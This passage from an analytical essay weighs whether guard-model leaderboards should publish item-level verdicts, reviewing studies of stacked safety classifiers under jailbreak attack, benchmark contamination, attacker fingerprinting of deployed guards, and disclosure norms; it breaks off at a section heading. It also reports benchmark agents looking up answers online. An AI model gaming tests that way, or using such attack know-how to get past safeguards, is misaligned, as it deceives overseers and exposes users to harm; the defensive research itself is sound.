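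BSSR1 is a weaker precedent for helping buyers. NIST identifies the systems only by type and approximate year, so nobody could have used the data to choose a product. The scores also measure how well the systems recognise people, and are of little use for judging how they handle deliberate attacks. CITeR's smaller *Fusion of presentation attack detection (liveness) and match score database* does include attacks. It has match scores and "liveness" scores for real users, impostors and attempts to fool a fingerprint sensor. It covers only 49 people, but its maintainers evidently thought they could release scores from attacks for research on combining defences.

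### Vetted researchers under EU law

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, uses gated access on a much larger scale. Under Article 40, researchers who meet certain conditions can get data that is already visible on very large online platforms and search engines, and those who meet additional conditions can apply for data that is not public (European Commission, 2025).

For non-public data, the researcher applies to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator responsible for the Digital Services Act. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established decides. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* lists the conditions, which include affiliation with a research institution and independence from commercial interests. The data must also be necessary and proportionate to the research, according to *Vetted Researcher Data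 Access*, a guide by the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

This arrangement is useful because the platform does not decide who may study it. A leaderboard maintainer that reviews its own applicants could favour friendly researchers or turn away critics, and an outside reviewer would reduce that risk. For guard models, a public AI institute or a university committee might review the applications.

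However, the system is slow to set up. The law firm RPC notes in *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) that researchers could not apply for non-public data until 29 October 2025. That was about three years after the EU adopted the law. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hinder researchers. A small non-profit would need a much simpler system.

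The same conditions would also exclude most buyers, because a company choosing a filter is not a research institution and has commercial interests. Vetted access can help researchers check a leaderboard's labels and publish general findings about combinations, but a buyer with three particular products in mind would have to hope that somebody had studied them.

### Agent logs

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests AI agents on tasks such as coding and booking flights, shows what outsiders can do with item-level results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The team released the logs of every run, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (pieces of text) from exchanges with the models.

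HAL's tasks involve little of the harmful text that makes guard-model data sensitive, but contamination is still a problem. Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face and looked up the answer. An agent that can find the benchmark online may also find the published logs. A maintainer can make this harder by encrypting the logs and sharing the password separately, so that an automated search turns up nothing readable. This would not stop a person who wanted the contents.

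Outsiders have since used the HAL data in two ways that need different amounts of detail. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 runs by 54 models using only whether the agent succeeded or failed in each run, not the text of the logs. These pass/fail results are the agent equivalent of a verdict table.

*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports four errors in the software behind agent leaderboards, three of them in HAL. All four were found from public files, without running an agent. HAL's maintainers reproduced the three HAL errors and added notes to the leaderboard within five weeks. Mistakes in how software records, scores or prices a run may not show up in a table of successes and failures.

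Before publication, Kapoor and colleagues also discovered from their logs that one of their agent set-ups had been leaking test data, and they dropped its results after paying for the runs. For guard models, a verdict table would let buyers compare combinations. Anyone checking the scoring software would also need the raw replies, probably under gated access.

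## Do benchmark verdicts predict a buyer's own results?

A verdict table records how guard models performed on the maintainer's prompts, but a buyer's users will send different ones. One response is that buyers should test combinations on their own traffic, and that maintainers owe them testing tools more than data. Waibl and colleagues lean toward this view, advising buyers to re-evaluate guard models under each deployment's constraints instead of relying on a fixed ranking. They also acknowledge that BELLS-O includes no real deployment traffic.

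A guard model's results can vary widely between tests. Ministral-3b detected 92.9% of harmful prompts in the input test, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. In the jailbreak tests, it detected 74.4%, with a false-positive rate of 29.3%. Lakera Guard wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts in the prompt-injection tests, 20.3% in the input test and 81.9% in the jailbreak tests.

### How well scores carry over to new prompts

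*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much a detector's performance drops on unfamiliar datasets. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four language models, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. For one model, AUC was 0.996 on new prompts from datasets used in training but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across the four models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

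The classifiers had partly learned to recognise datasets. Fomin used 17 datasets after merging two similar ones, and 11 of them contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly by recognising their source. Commercial guard models could have the same weakness if their developers trained them on the public collections that leaderboards use. The drop may be a different size for those models, though, because Fomin measured it on classifiers built for the study.

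Model rankings may be more stable than error rates. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared language models as content moderators and found that their rates of misses and false alarms depended on the benchmark. One model missed 54% of harmful content while wrongly flagging only 10% of harmless content. Yet the ranking by average score stayed the same whichever benchmark the study removed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because removing one benchmark from an average is a much easier test than predicting results on a new one.

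Thresholds set on one dataset transfer badly to another. *GuardNet* (2026), which combines several small detectors by averaging their scores, reports that its results depend strongly on the data used to set the threshold. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one detector to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. Those prompts were deliberately similar to harmful ones, but some buyers' customers also ask innocent questions about dangerous subjects.

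### Seven safeguards under attack

The claim that two defences "fail together" can mean several things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured three of them separately:

- whether the same harmful aims get past each defence when an attacker tailors a prompt to each one
- whether two defences fail on the same prompt
- what gets past the assembled system when an attacker targets all of it at once

A verdict table covers only failures on the same prompt.

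The researchers tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and again on Llama-2-7B, both older open models. The safeguards were a guard model, two probes that read the main model's activations, a filter for improbable text, a check for odd strings, an instruction that encourages refusal, and a wrapper that runs altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. An automated attacker that was told which defence it faced tried to achieve 100 harmful aims in three independent runs. A second automated attacker repeated the test with about a thirtieth of the attempts.

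For harmful aims, the important baseline is the unprotected Vicuna model. When the researchers attacked it repeatedly, the correlation between successes in two runs averaged 0.620, based on three values ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. The 15 pairs of safeguards that excluded the guard model had correlations of 0.488 to 0.646. Given the spread in the baseline values, none was distinguishable from 0.620.

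This doesn't mean the safeguards fail independently. Some aims were easier to achieve than others, whatever the defence. After the researchers allowed for these differences, the average correlation among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

A leaderboard's joint miss rate could also be a poor guide to a buyer's own if the buyer's harmful prompts are harder or easier to recognise. Suppose one in ten of the leaderboard's harmful prompts is hard, and two guards each miss half of the hard prompts and 2% of the others, independently within each group. Each guard then misses 6.8% overall, and both miss 2.5%. The same guards would both miss 0.5% of a buyer's harmful prompts if only 2% were hard, and 7.5% if 30% were.

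On shared prompts, four of the seven safeguards let nearly everything through to Vicuna unchanged. Two of them blocked none of the 800 attack prompts, so their results were identical to having no defence. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 but barely reduced the number of harmful answers, because Llama-2 would have refused most of those prompts anyway. Guard-model leaderboards usually leave out the main model. If a buyer's main model would refuse a prompt, blocking that prompt adds no protection, and a prompt that every guard misses produces no harmful answer.

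Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked systems that combined several safeguards. They compared each system's attack success rate with an estimate from the single-safeguard runs, the share of aims that had succeeded against every member separately. For the six safeguards other than the guard model, the estimate was 47% and the measured rate was 57%. For four pairs, the estimates were 59% to 67% and the measured rates were 66% to 76%. None of those pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The estimate was too low in every comparison with enough failures to show a difference, including one on Llama-2.

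For the pairs, random variation between attack runs could explain most of the gap that the researchers attribute to interactions between safeguards. If two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on 74% of aims, with a correlation of 0.620 between them, both would succeed on only about 67%. That is a seven-point gap with no safeguards present, and the gaps for the four pairs were seven to nine points. A verdict table avoids this particular error because every guard model judges the same fixed prompts.

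The estimated false-refusal rate was also too low, at 60% compared with a measured 83%. The whole gap came from 23 harmless prompts that the model refused when the safeguards were combined but not when any one of them was used alone, probably because some of the safeguards do more than return a verdict.

The guard model's result is the most relevant to buyers. The first attacker succeeded in 3% of its attempts against the guard model, while the second succeeded in 19%, despite making fewer attempts. A leaderboard that uses one fixed set of attacks could therefore greatly overstate the protection a guard model gives.

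A large limitation for this purpose is that only one of the study's seven safeguards was a guard model of the kind that leaderboards rank, so the study did not test any pair of guard models. It also covers only one-message attacks on two small models from 2023. The guard model failed so rarely against the first attacker that its correlations with other safeguards were unstable. Measuring overlap between good guard models takes far more than 100 harmful prompts.

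### Direct tests of combinations

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested combinations of guard models directly. They ran five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with 100 harmful goals and measured how much, on average, each defence reduced the attacks' success. An attack succeeded on a goal if any of its permitted attempts worked. In every combination, a flag from any one guard model was enough to trigger a block.

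The table gives the results for the eight pairs of filters that Luo and Han report. The last column multiplies the share of attack success that remains with one filter alone by the share that remains with the other alone. This is only a rough test of independence because the figures are averages over different attacks. "OSS" is their label for a model with 20 billion parameters.

| Pair | Placed on | Reduction, better member alone | Reduction, pair | Predicted by multiplying |
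|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard + WildGuard | Input | 79.9% | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Prompt Guard + OSS | Input | 70.1% | 82.3% | 86.2% |
| Perplexity filter + OSS | Input | 70.1% | 76.4% | 75.8% |
| Perplexity filter + Prompt Guard | Input | 54.0% | 69.6% | 62.8% |
| Llama Guard + WildGuard | Output | 70.8% | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| WildGuard + GuardReasoner | Output | 70.8% | 81.4% | 90.4% |
| WildGuard + YuFeng-XGuard | Output | 70.8% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
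| Llama Guard + YuFeng-XGuard | Output | 67.0% | 70.5% | 72.2% |

Every pair beat its better member by 3.5 to 15.6 points, but all six pairs of guard models did worse than multiplication predicts. With WildGuard and GuardReasoner, for example, about 19% of attacks still succeeded, nearly twice the predicted 10%. The two pairs that include a perplexity filter, which looks for statistically unusual text, did as well as predicted or better. Yang's agent study found a similar contrast between pairs of language-model judges and a judge paired with pattern-matching rules.

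These results partly conflict with those of Alotaibi and Ahmed, who found no benefit from pairing safeguards. None of their four pairs included the guard model, and several of the paired safeguards blocked almost nothing under attack. Their attacker also adapted to each defence, whereas Luo and Han chose attacks that worked well on undefended models. Luo and Han acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at specific defences, so a buyer who faces a determined attacker could see smaller reductions than they report.

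Luo and Han also provide some of the best evidence that results for combinations carry over. They took three combinations chosen on the older models and tested them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with 200 harmful goals, few of which were in the original set. Prompt Guard with WildGuard had reduced attack success by 86.7% on the older models, and reduced it by 90.4% and 84.8% on the two newer ones. The two larger combinations stayed within about three points of their earlier results, and the three ranked in the same order on both models. However, the test reused the same five attacks, and three combinations are too few to show that a full ranking would hold.

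The effect on ordinary users was harder to predict. Prompt Guard with WildGuard wrongly blocked 1.2% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, while the larger combinations blocked 7.2% to 8.0%. But on a separate measure of the protected model's answer quality, the small pair did worst on both newer models. A buyer's choice would depend on which measure better reflects its users' experience.

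In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that a probe on the main model's activations and a separate classifier can be more robust together than either is alone. Anthropic built this combination for its own models, its developers ran the tests, and outside companies can't buy it as a separate product. Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes, however, added almost nothing, so a buyer would have to test a particular probe and classifier to know whether combining them helps.

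Choosing guard models from different companies is not a reliable way to avoid shared errors either. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make similar errors, which suggests that mixing companies should help. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which studied language models as judges, the effect of model family varied by dataset. Two versions of one judge that differed only in a random training setting had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, so different models' errors were less correlated but still not independent.

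None of these studies compares a pair's joint misses on a leaderboard with its joint misses on a company's traffic. That comparison would answer the question most directly.

### What 100,000 requests can show

A buyer can test several guard models in a shadow deployment, where the models run on a copy of live traffic but can't block anything. In a shadow deployment by Cunningham and colleagues, their new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with the 0.38% refusal rate reported for an earlier version.

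Suppose a buyer does the same with 100,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. The 99,900 harmless requests are ample for measuring false alarms. If gpt-oss-120b with ministral-3b wrongly flags 1.7% of them, the 95% interval is about 1.6% to 1.8%, compared with 0.7% to about 4.3% on the 300 harmless prompts of BELLS-O. The buyer can estimate the false-alarm rate with almost no labelling, because correct flags add at most 0.1 percentage points to the share of all requests flagged.

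The same sample has about 100 harmful requests. At the BELLS-O rates, gpt-oss-120b with ministral-3b would miss about two of them, and gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3Guard would miss three. The buyer would need roughly 900 to 3,500 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small at the usual 5% significance level, depending on how many misses the two pairs share. If 0.1% of requests are harmful, that means 0.9 million to 3.5 million requests in total.

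The buyer also has to find the harmful requests. At 30 seconds each, reading all 100,000 requests would take more than 800 hours. Reading only the flagged ones is much quicker but can't reveal a joint miss, because no member flagged it. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would have only about a 2% chance of including either of the two harmful requests that the first pair missed.

Ecologists count animals with a standard method that estimates how many two imperfect searches both missed. A buyer could use it to estimate how many harmful requests two guards both missed, by multiplying the number that only the first guard flagged by the number that only the second flagged, then dividing by the number that both flagged. The method assumes that the guards' misses are independent. For gpt-oss-120b and ministral-3b on the BELLS-O input test, it gives 50 × 54 / 973, or about 3 joint misses,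 but the published counts imply 23, so a buyer who relied on it would think the pair was far safer than it is.

A buyer can still use local traffic to see what a second guard model adds, by reading the requests that only the second model flags and counting the harmful ones. The BELLS-O rates suggest that adding ministral-3b to gpt-oss-120b would catch four or five more harmful requests in this sample. That is enough to show that the second model catches something the first misses, but too few to compare it reliably with another candidate.

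All of this depends on how common harmful requests are. If they make up 5% of a buyer's traffic, 100,000 requests contain 5,000 harmful ones, and the main difficulty is labelling them. That buyer needs a leaderboard's data much less.

Traffic also changes after the test. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used safety classifiers to detect such changes. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, the best pair detected 48, and adding a third classifier detected no more. The study did not adjust the thresholds for the extra false alarms that come with more classifiers, so the gain from the second may be overstated. A buyer could use such detections to decide when to repeat a shadow deployment.

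### Which questions need which test

| Question | Leaderboard verdicts | Buyer's own traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Which pairs share the fewest misses? | Good enough for a shortlist | Too few harmful requests on most services |
| What share of harmful requests will get through? | Rough, even after adjusting for the buyer's mix of harms | Rarely measurable, because joint misses stay hidden |
| How many harmless requests will the combination block? | Can rule out the worst guard models | Precise after a short shadow deployment |
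| Which threshold suits the service? | A starting point, if the maintainer releases scores | Needed to set the false-alarm rate |
| How long will users wait? | Depends on the maintainer's set-up | Directly measurable |
| What can an attacker who adapts get through? | Not measurable with fixed prompts | Ordinary traffic gives little indication |

Adjusting for a buyer's mix of harms can change a pair's expected miss rate substantially. If a pair misses 6% of self-harm prompts and 1% of prompts in each of the other ten BELLS-O categories, its average miss rate on the test is about 1.5%. For a buyer whose harmful requests are half self-harm, the expected rate is 3.5%. Buyers can make this correction only if the maintainer publishes joint misses by category, and the correction still assumes that the test's self-harm prompts resemble those that users send.

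The do-it-yourself view is therefore right about false alarms, thresholds and delay, for which buyers need software more than data. It is much weaker for joint misses, because most buyers will not see enough harmful requests to compare good combinations. A maintainer that offers only tools leaves them without the information that is hardest to collect. A company may also be unable to use the tools if they come with a noncommercial licence, as CeSIA's software does.

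A sensible buyer would use a verdict table to choose three or four combinations and run those in shadow deployment. A buyer who expects determined attackers would also need people to attack the assembled system. Cunningham and colleagues' testers spent more than 1,700 hours on this, which few buyers could match. But even a small test would cover deliberate attacks on the whole system, which neither the table nor shadow deployment does.

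## What released data gives attackers, and vendors who tune to the test

A table that helps a buyer find a strong combination also shows which combinations are weak. Attackers could use it to choose targets, and vendors to raise their scores without improving their products. An attacker gains most from knowing which prompts get past the guard models, while a vendor can gain from any test prompt whose correct label it knows, including those its guard model already catches.

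### What an attacker would learn

The least sensitive thing an attacker could learn is that one combination is weaker than another. On the BELLS-O input test, 23 of 1,100 harmful prompts get past both gpt-oss-120b and ministral-3b, while 54 get past both Granite Guardian and PolyGuard-Qwen. If an attacker's requests resemble the test prompts, about one in 48 would get past the first pair and one in 20 past the second. Knowing this helps only an attacker who knows which pair each product uses and doesn't mind which product they attack.

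Knowing which harm category a pair is weak in helps an attacker more. Suppose 20 of the second pair's 54 joint misses fell in one category of 100 prompts. One request in five would then get through in that category, compared with about one in 29 elsewhere. But most attackers already know what they want, and someone seeking help with fraud gains nothing from learning that a pair is weak on self-harm.

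Much of this information is already public for single guard models. Waibl and colleagues list 30 cases in which a system's detection rate in one category is at least 20 points below its overall rate. They also report each system's detection rate for different kinds of jailbreak. Those rates are probably more useful to an attacker than any count of joint misses.

A prompt that gets past the guard is the most valuable item to an attacker, who can use it immediately. But if it is a plain request rather than a reusable jailbreak, it helps only someone who wants that particular answer, and the main model may still refuse it.

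| Released item | What it adds for someone who can run or query the guard models | What it adds for a casual attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rates | Almost nothing | Which guard models are weakest |
| Rates by harm category | Almost nothing | Which subjects get through more often |
| Discordant counts | Saves a short test run | Which pairs are weakest |
| Verdict table without prompts | Results for services they can't easily test | Weak points of larger groups, by category if the table includes it |
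| Confidence scores without prompts | Results for services they can't easily test | Almost nothing |
| Prompts with verdicts | A starting list for further attempts | Prompts that pass a known combination |

Anyone with modest technical skill can produce most of this cheaply, because the five best detectors on the input test all have public weights. An attacker can search for attacks that several detectors all miss on a rented processor, where the operator of the target product can't notice the attempts.

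Well-resourced attackers would run such tests anyway, because they can use the exact requests they care about and change them after each failure. Released data would mainly save them some preparation. It would help them more against closed services, because the operators can log suspicious queries and suspend accounts.

A casual attacker who won't set up any guard models has more to gain from a ready-made list of prompts that get past them. The list matters most when the protected model can do something that freely downloadable, unprotected models can't.

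Released data is also less useful to an attacker who doesn't know which guard models a product uses, because the attacker can't look up their joint misses. Prompts and verdicts together could help the attacker identify the models, by comparing what the product blocks with what each possible combination would block. Verdicts without prompts don't allow this. Identifying one of the 276 BELLS-O pairs would take at least nine block-or-allow results, and more in practice, because the main model's own refusals can look like blocks. A buyer who names its guard models publicly, or whose vendor names it as a customer, should assume that attackers know which ones it uses.

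### Should a defence depend on secrecy?

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and users can easily change it. Security engineers have since applied this principle well beyond ciphers. For guard models, it suggests that a combination is unsafe if it works only while nobody knows its failure rate.

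A buyer's choice of guard models is the closest thing it has to a cryptographic key. But the 24 systems on the input test form only 2,300 pairs and groups of three, equivalent to a key of about 11 bits, while modern ciphers typically use 128 or more. Buyers who read the same table will also tend to choose the same few combinations. This is a real drawback of publishing the data, because a list of prompts that one popular pair misses would then work against many products.

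The principle also doesn't fit guard models perfectly. Nobody knows a practical way to break a good modern cipher without the key, whereas every guard model on the input test misses some harmful prompts. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that flaws in machine-learning models are often harder to identify precisely than software flaws, but can be easy to exploit. According to an article from techUK (2025), a British technology trade association, the standard process for reporting and ranking software vulnerabilities won't work for AI. A programmer can often fix software by correcting a faulty line of code, but a developer may have to retrain a guard model to fix it, which can make it miss prompts it used to catch. A published list of failures could therefore stay useful to attackers for some time.

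How long released data stays useful to attackers depends on who runs the guard model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. A company that hosts its own guard model can update it for every customer at once, but buyers who download a guard model have to install the new version themselves, and some never will.

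Buyers who combine guard models can add another one more quickly than developers can fix the existing ones. Granite Guardian and PolyGuard-Qwen share 54 misses, but ministral-3b shares only 32 with PolyGuard-Qwen, so all three together can miss at most 32. Adding ministral-3b would therefore remove at least 22 joint misses, though it would raise the false-positive rate to about 2%. A determined attacker could get these counts by running the models, but most buyers would need them to be published.

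The argument for secrecy is therefore weak for counts and for verdicts released without their prompts, because a capable attacker can measure most of what buyers would learn from them. It is much stronger for prompts known to get past guard models, especially reusable jailbreaks.

### Reporting flaws in safeguards

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor before they tell the public. *From bugs to bypasses*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explores how far this approach suits AI safeguards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, the two bodies think OpenAI's and Anthropic's rewards for reporting bypasses could be useful. Professional Security reports that they also propose principles for running such programmes and warn that companies may otherwise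 mishandle the reports. Although the Infosecurity headline refers to public disclosure, supporting reward programmes does not imply support for publishing prompts that work.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Nine allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations and only three accept anonymous reports. Four accept reports only about one company's products. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, so anyone who reports the same flaw to several companies must repeat much of the work. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts and built a form that can send one report to several recipients.

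Joint misses show why shared reporting is needed, because they often concern two or more developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes centres that would pass reports to organisations subscribed to a tag, such as a model's name. A guard model's developer could subscribe to its model's name and receive the prompts the model misses. The newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) similarly treats universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, as a coordination problem rather than one vendor's bug.

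If a leaderboard's maintainer privately tells a vendor which test prompts its guard model misses, the vendor can train on those prompts and score better without fixing the underlying weakness. Private reporting doesn't create this problem for ordinary software. One solution is to report a random half of the missed prompts and withhold the rest. If two models both miss the same 54 prompts, the maintainer would report 27. If an updated model then catches 20 of those but only two of the 27 withheld prompts, its developer has mostly fixed the reported examples rather than the weakness.

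Young (2025) published results for ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* but withheld detailed attack templates. Young says that organisations using the models received notice before publication, and argues that sophisticated attackers probably use similar methods already, while defenders need the information to improve their systems. A maintainer who publishes verdicts without prompts could make the same argument.

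### Evidence of attacks based on leaderboard data

Waibl and colleagues and Young both discuss how people could misuse their work, but neither paper cites an attack traced to leaderboard data. Waibl and colleagues consider the harmful text in their datasets to be the realistic danger, and their discussion of misuse doesn't mention the failure rates they publish.

This is weak evidence that publication is safe. It comes from two benchmark papers rather than a survey of incidents, and few maintainers have released a verdict table that an attacker could use. Use of a table would also be hard to detect, since the attack would look like any other harmful request.

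A maintainer could get better evidence by publishing a random half of the prompts that a combination misses. If the published half appeared in products' logs much more often than the unpublished half, people would probably be copying the published prompts. Some of them would be researchers or curious users, so investigators would also need to look at what each person did next.

If a leaderboard released verdicts without prompts, evidence that attackers had used them would be less direct. Attacks might shift toward a category soon after a table showed that a popular combination was weak there. That could be a coincidence, unless attacks on products with other guard models stayed the same. An attacker's own notes or messages would be clearer evidence than either pattern.

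### Do guard models score too high on public prompts?

Tuning is easier to study because it should make a guard model better at prompts that were public during its development than at new ones. Young tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests contamination as a possible cause but acknowledges that the study can't prove it.

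The comparison is uneven because, going by the paper's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that flags almost nothing gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, so it scores much better on the public set even if it detects harmful prompts equally badly in both.

Comparing detection rates for harmful prompts alone is fairer. These rates, calculated from Young's figures, are ranges because the paper doesn't give separate results for the ten new harmless prompts. Young's comparison leaves out one of the ten guard models.

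| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection, public harmful prompts | Detection, new harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
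| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

For Llama Guard 3 8B, the 26-point accuracy gap disappears. Granite Guardian 3.2, which Young singles out for having the smallest gap, shows no clear gap either. But the three most accurate models still do much worse on the new prompts, with detection falling by at least 53 points for Qwen3Guard, 39 for WildGuard and 31 for Granite Guardian 3.3.

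Contamination isn't the only possible reason. The purpose of the new prompts is less obvious than that of many of the public ones, so they could be harder even for a guard model trained on neither set. Some don't seem harmful. Young's examples include a customer asking for a late refund after a grandmother's death, and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. The paper apparently counts both as prompts a guard model should block.

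But questionable labels can't explain the whole drop. Even if 30 of the 135 new prompts labeled harmful were really harmless and Qwen3Guard correctly passed all of them, it would have caught only 37% to 47% of the rest.

Qwen3Guard's middle label, "Controversial", may also have contributed. Young's description of the scoring mentions only safe and unsafe labels, and indirect requests seem especially likely to get the middle one. On the BELLS-O input test, Qwen3Guard's detection rate changes by 12.6 points depending on how this label is counted. The wording of the instruction is a less likely cause, because Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy varied by only one point across the seven versions Young tried.

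BELLS-O allows a fairer comparison, because its public prompts and the team's own are all clearly harmful. These are the results for the five best detectors.

| Guard model | Detection, 420 public prompts | Detection, 300 prompts by the team | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 97.9% | 91.0% | 6.9 |
| ministral-3b | 92.3% | 89.7% | 2.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 98.0% | 88.9% | 9.1 |
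| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 96.0% | 87.0% | 9.0 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 98.6% | 84.8% | 13.8 |

Qwen3Guard drops about seven points here, but more than 50 in Young's study. Much of the larger drop therefore probably comes from the kind of prompts Young wrote or from the scoring.

Across all 24 systems, the median drop is 11.7 points for the 15 specialised guard models and 9.1 for the nine general models. If the drop happened mainly because specialised developers tuned to public collections, their models should drop much more than the general ones. The comparison isn't decisive, because the developers of general models may have trained on the same collections.

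Even these smaller drops change the ranking. PolyGuard-Qwen is first of the five on public prompts and last on the team's own, while ministral-3b moves from last to second. Each rate on the team's prompts could be off by three or four points, so the exact order is uncertain, but a leaderboard that used only public collections could easily lead buyers to choose the wrong model. It could also mislead them about combinations, since two guard models that had both learned the public prompts would show fewer joint misses than they would on new prompts.

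Neither study measures what happens after a maintainer releases a test. A maintainer could find out by publishing a random half of the test's prompts and comparing how later versions of each guard model score on the two halves. With 550 harmful prompts in each half, detecting 97% of the published prompts and 93% of the hidden ones would be a statistically clear difference (p ≈ 0.002). A gap of 95% to 93% could easily be chance, so this method would catch heavy tuning but not slight tuning.

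### Tuning without the prompts

A verdict table without prompts gives a vendor no text to train on, but the vendor can still see which harm categories it does worse in than its rivals and collect more training data for those categories. That may raise its score, and it should also improve the product.

Raw confidence scores allow some tuning even without the text. A vendor could set its threshold just above the highest score among the 300 harmless prompts, then advertise zero false positives. New harmless prompts of the same kind would still exceed that threshold about 0.3% of the time (1 in 301). The maintainer can correct for this by testing the new threshold on prompts whose scores it hasn't published.

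Vendors may also worry that rivals will train on their verdicts. To imitate a guard model, a rival needs the prompts as well as the verdicts, so a table without the prompt text would not help. A release with text would provide 1,400 examples per product from the input test, but the maintainer's labels already give the right answer to each. Qwen3Guard's verdicts differ from the labels on 56 prompts, all misses that a rival has little reason to copy. Confidence scores and written explanations, if released with the prompts, would help a rival more because they show how sure a model was or why it objected.

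A rival that wants to copy a commercial service can get far more data by querying it than from a leaderboard's published verdicts. GPT-5.2 costs $0.95 per 1,000 prompts on the BELLS-O output test. At that price, 100,000 verdicts on texts the rival chooses would cost $95. The vendor's terms may forbid this, and the vendor can watch for unusually heavy use. Publishing the leaderboard's verdicts doesn't weaken either protection.

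## What release costs, and who can require it

Publishing existing results costs a maintainer very little. Keeping them current costs more, mostly for staff time, and the expense is ongoing. A maintainer that could easily afford to publish its results might still refuse because it expects buyers to demand updates.

### Publishing results that exist

The verdict table for the BELLS-O input test has 33,600 entries and would take up about 70 kilobytes as plain text, less than most photographs. CeSIA already hosts its datasets and software online, so hosting the table would cost it nothing extra.

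To prepare the data for release, someone has to merge the result files, replace the prompt identifiers with random numbers, choose a licence, and write notes on versions and missing verdicts. A person who knows the files could probably do this in a few days, most of them spent on the notes.

CeSIA would also have to choose which run to publish, because it ran the content-moderation tests five times. Waibl and colleagues found that each significance test had the same outcome in all five runs, so one run would be enough for most buyers. The clearest exception is a buyer considering gpt-oss-20b, who would want all five because the model returned no verdict on 260 to 299 of the 1,400 input prompts, depending on the run.

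### Running the tests again

New results are also cheap to produce, at least for content moderation. A downloadable guard model that processes prompts in large batches can complete one of the two content-moderation sets for 0.1 to 6 cents. The table totals the prices that Waibl and colleagues report for one pass through each group of tests.

| Tests | Systems | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both content-moderation sets, downloadable guard models in batches | 10 | $0.24 |
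| Both content-moderation sets, hosted systems | 12 | $7.74 |
| Six jailbreak and prompt-injection sets | 19 | about $148 |

The hosted total leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Microsoft's analyze-text, which have no reported cost on these sets. The first row covers less than ten minutes of processor time and excludes the time to install and load each model, which could easily cost more than the test.

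The jailbreak and prompt-injection sets cost more because they contain 21,277 prompts per system and several of the systems are expensive closed models. One pass costs about $27 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83 cents for ministral-3b. Five closed models (two versions each of GPT and Claude Sonnet, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash) account for about $120 of the $148.

Repeating the whole evaluation as CeSIA ran it, with five passes for content moderation and one for the rest, would therefore cost about $190, or less than $2,300 a year if done monthly. A small non-profit could easily afford that, though the figure excludes pay for the person who runs the tests.

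Replacing the prompts takes far more work. The team wrote 400 of the 1,400 input prompts by hand, and two authors approved every prompt. If each reading took a minute, approval alone would have taken about 47 hours. A maintainer that retires its test every year to publish everything has to repeat this work and then run every system on the new prompts.

### The labour

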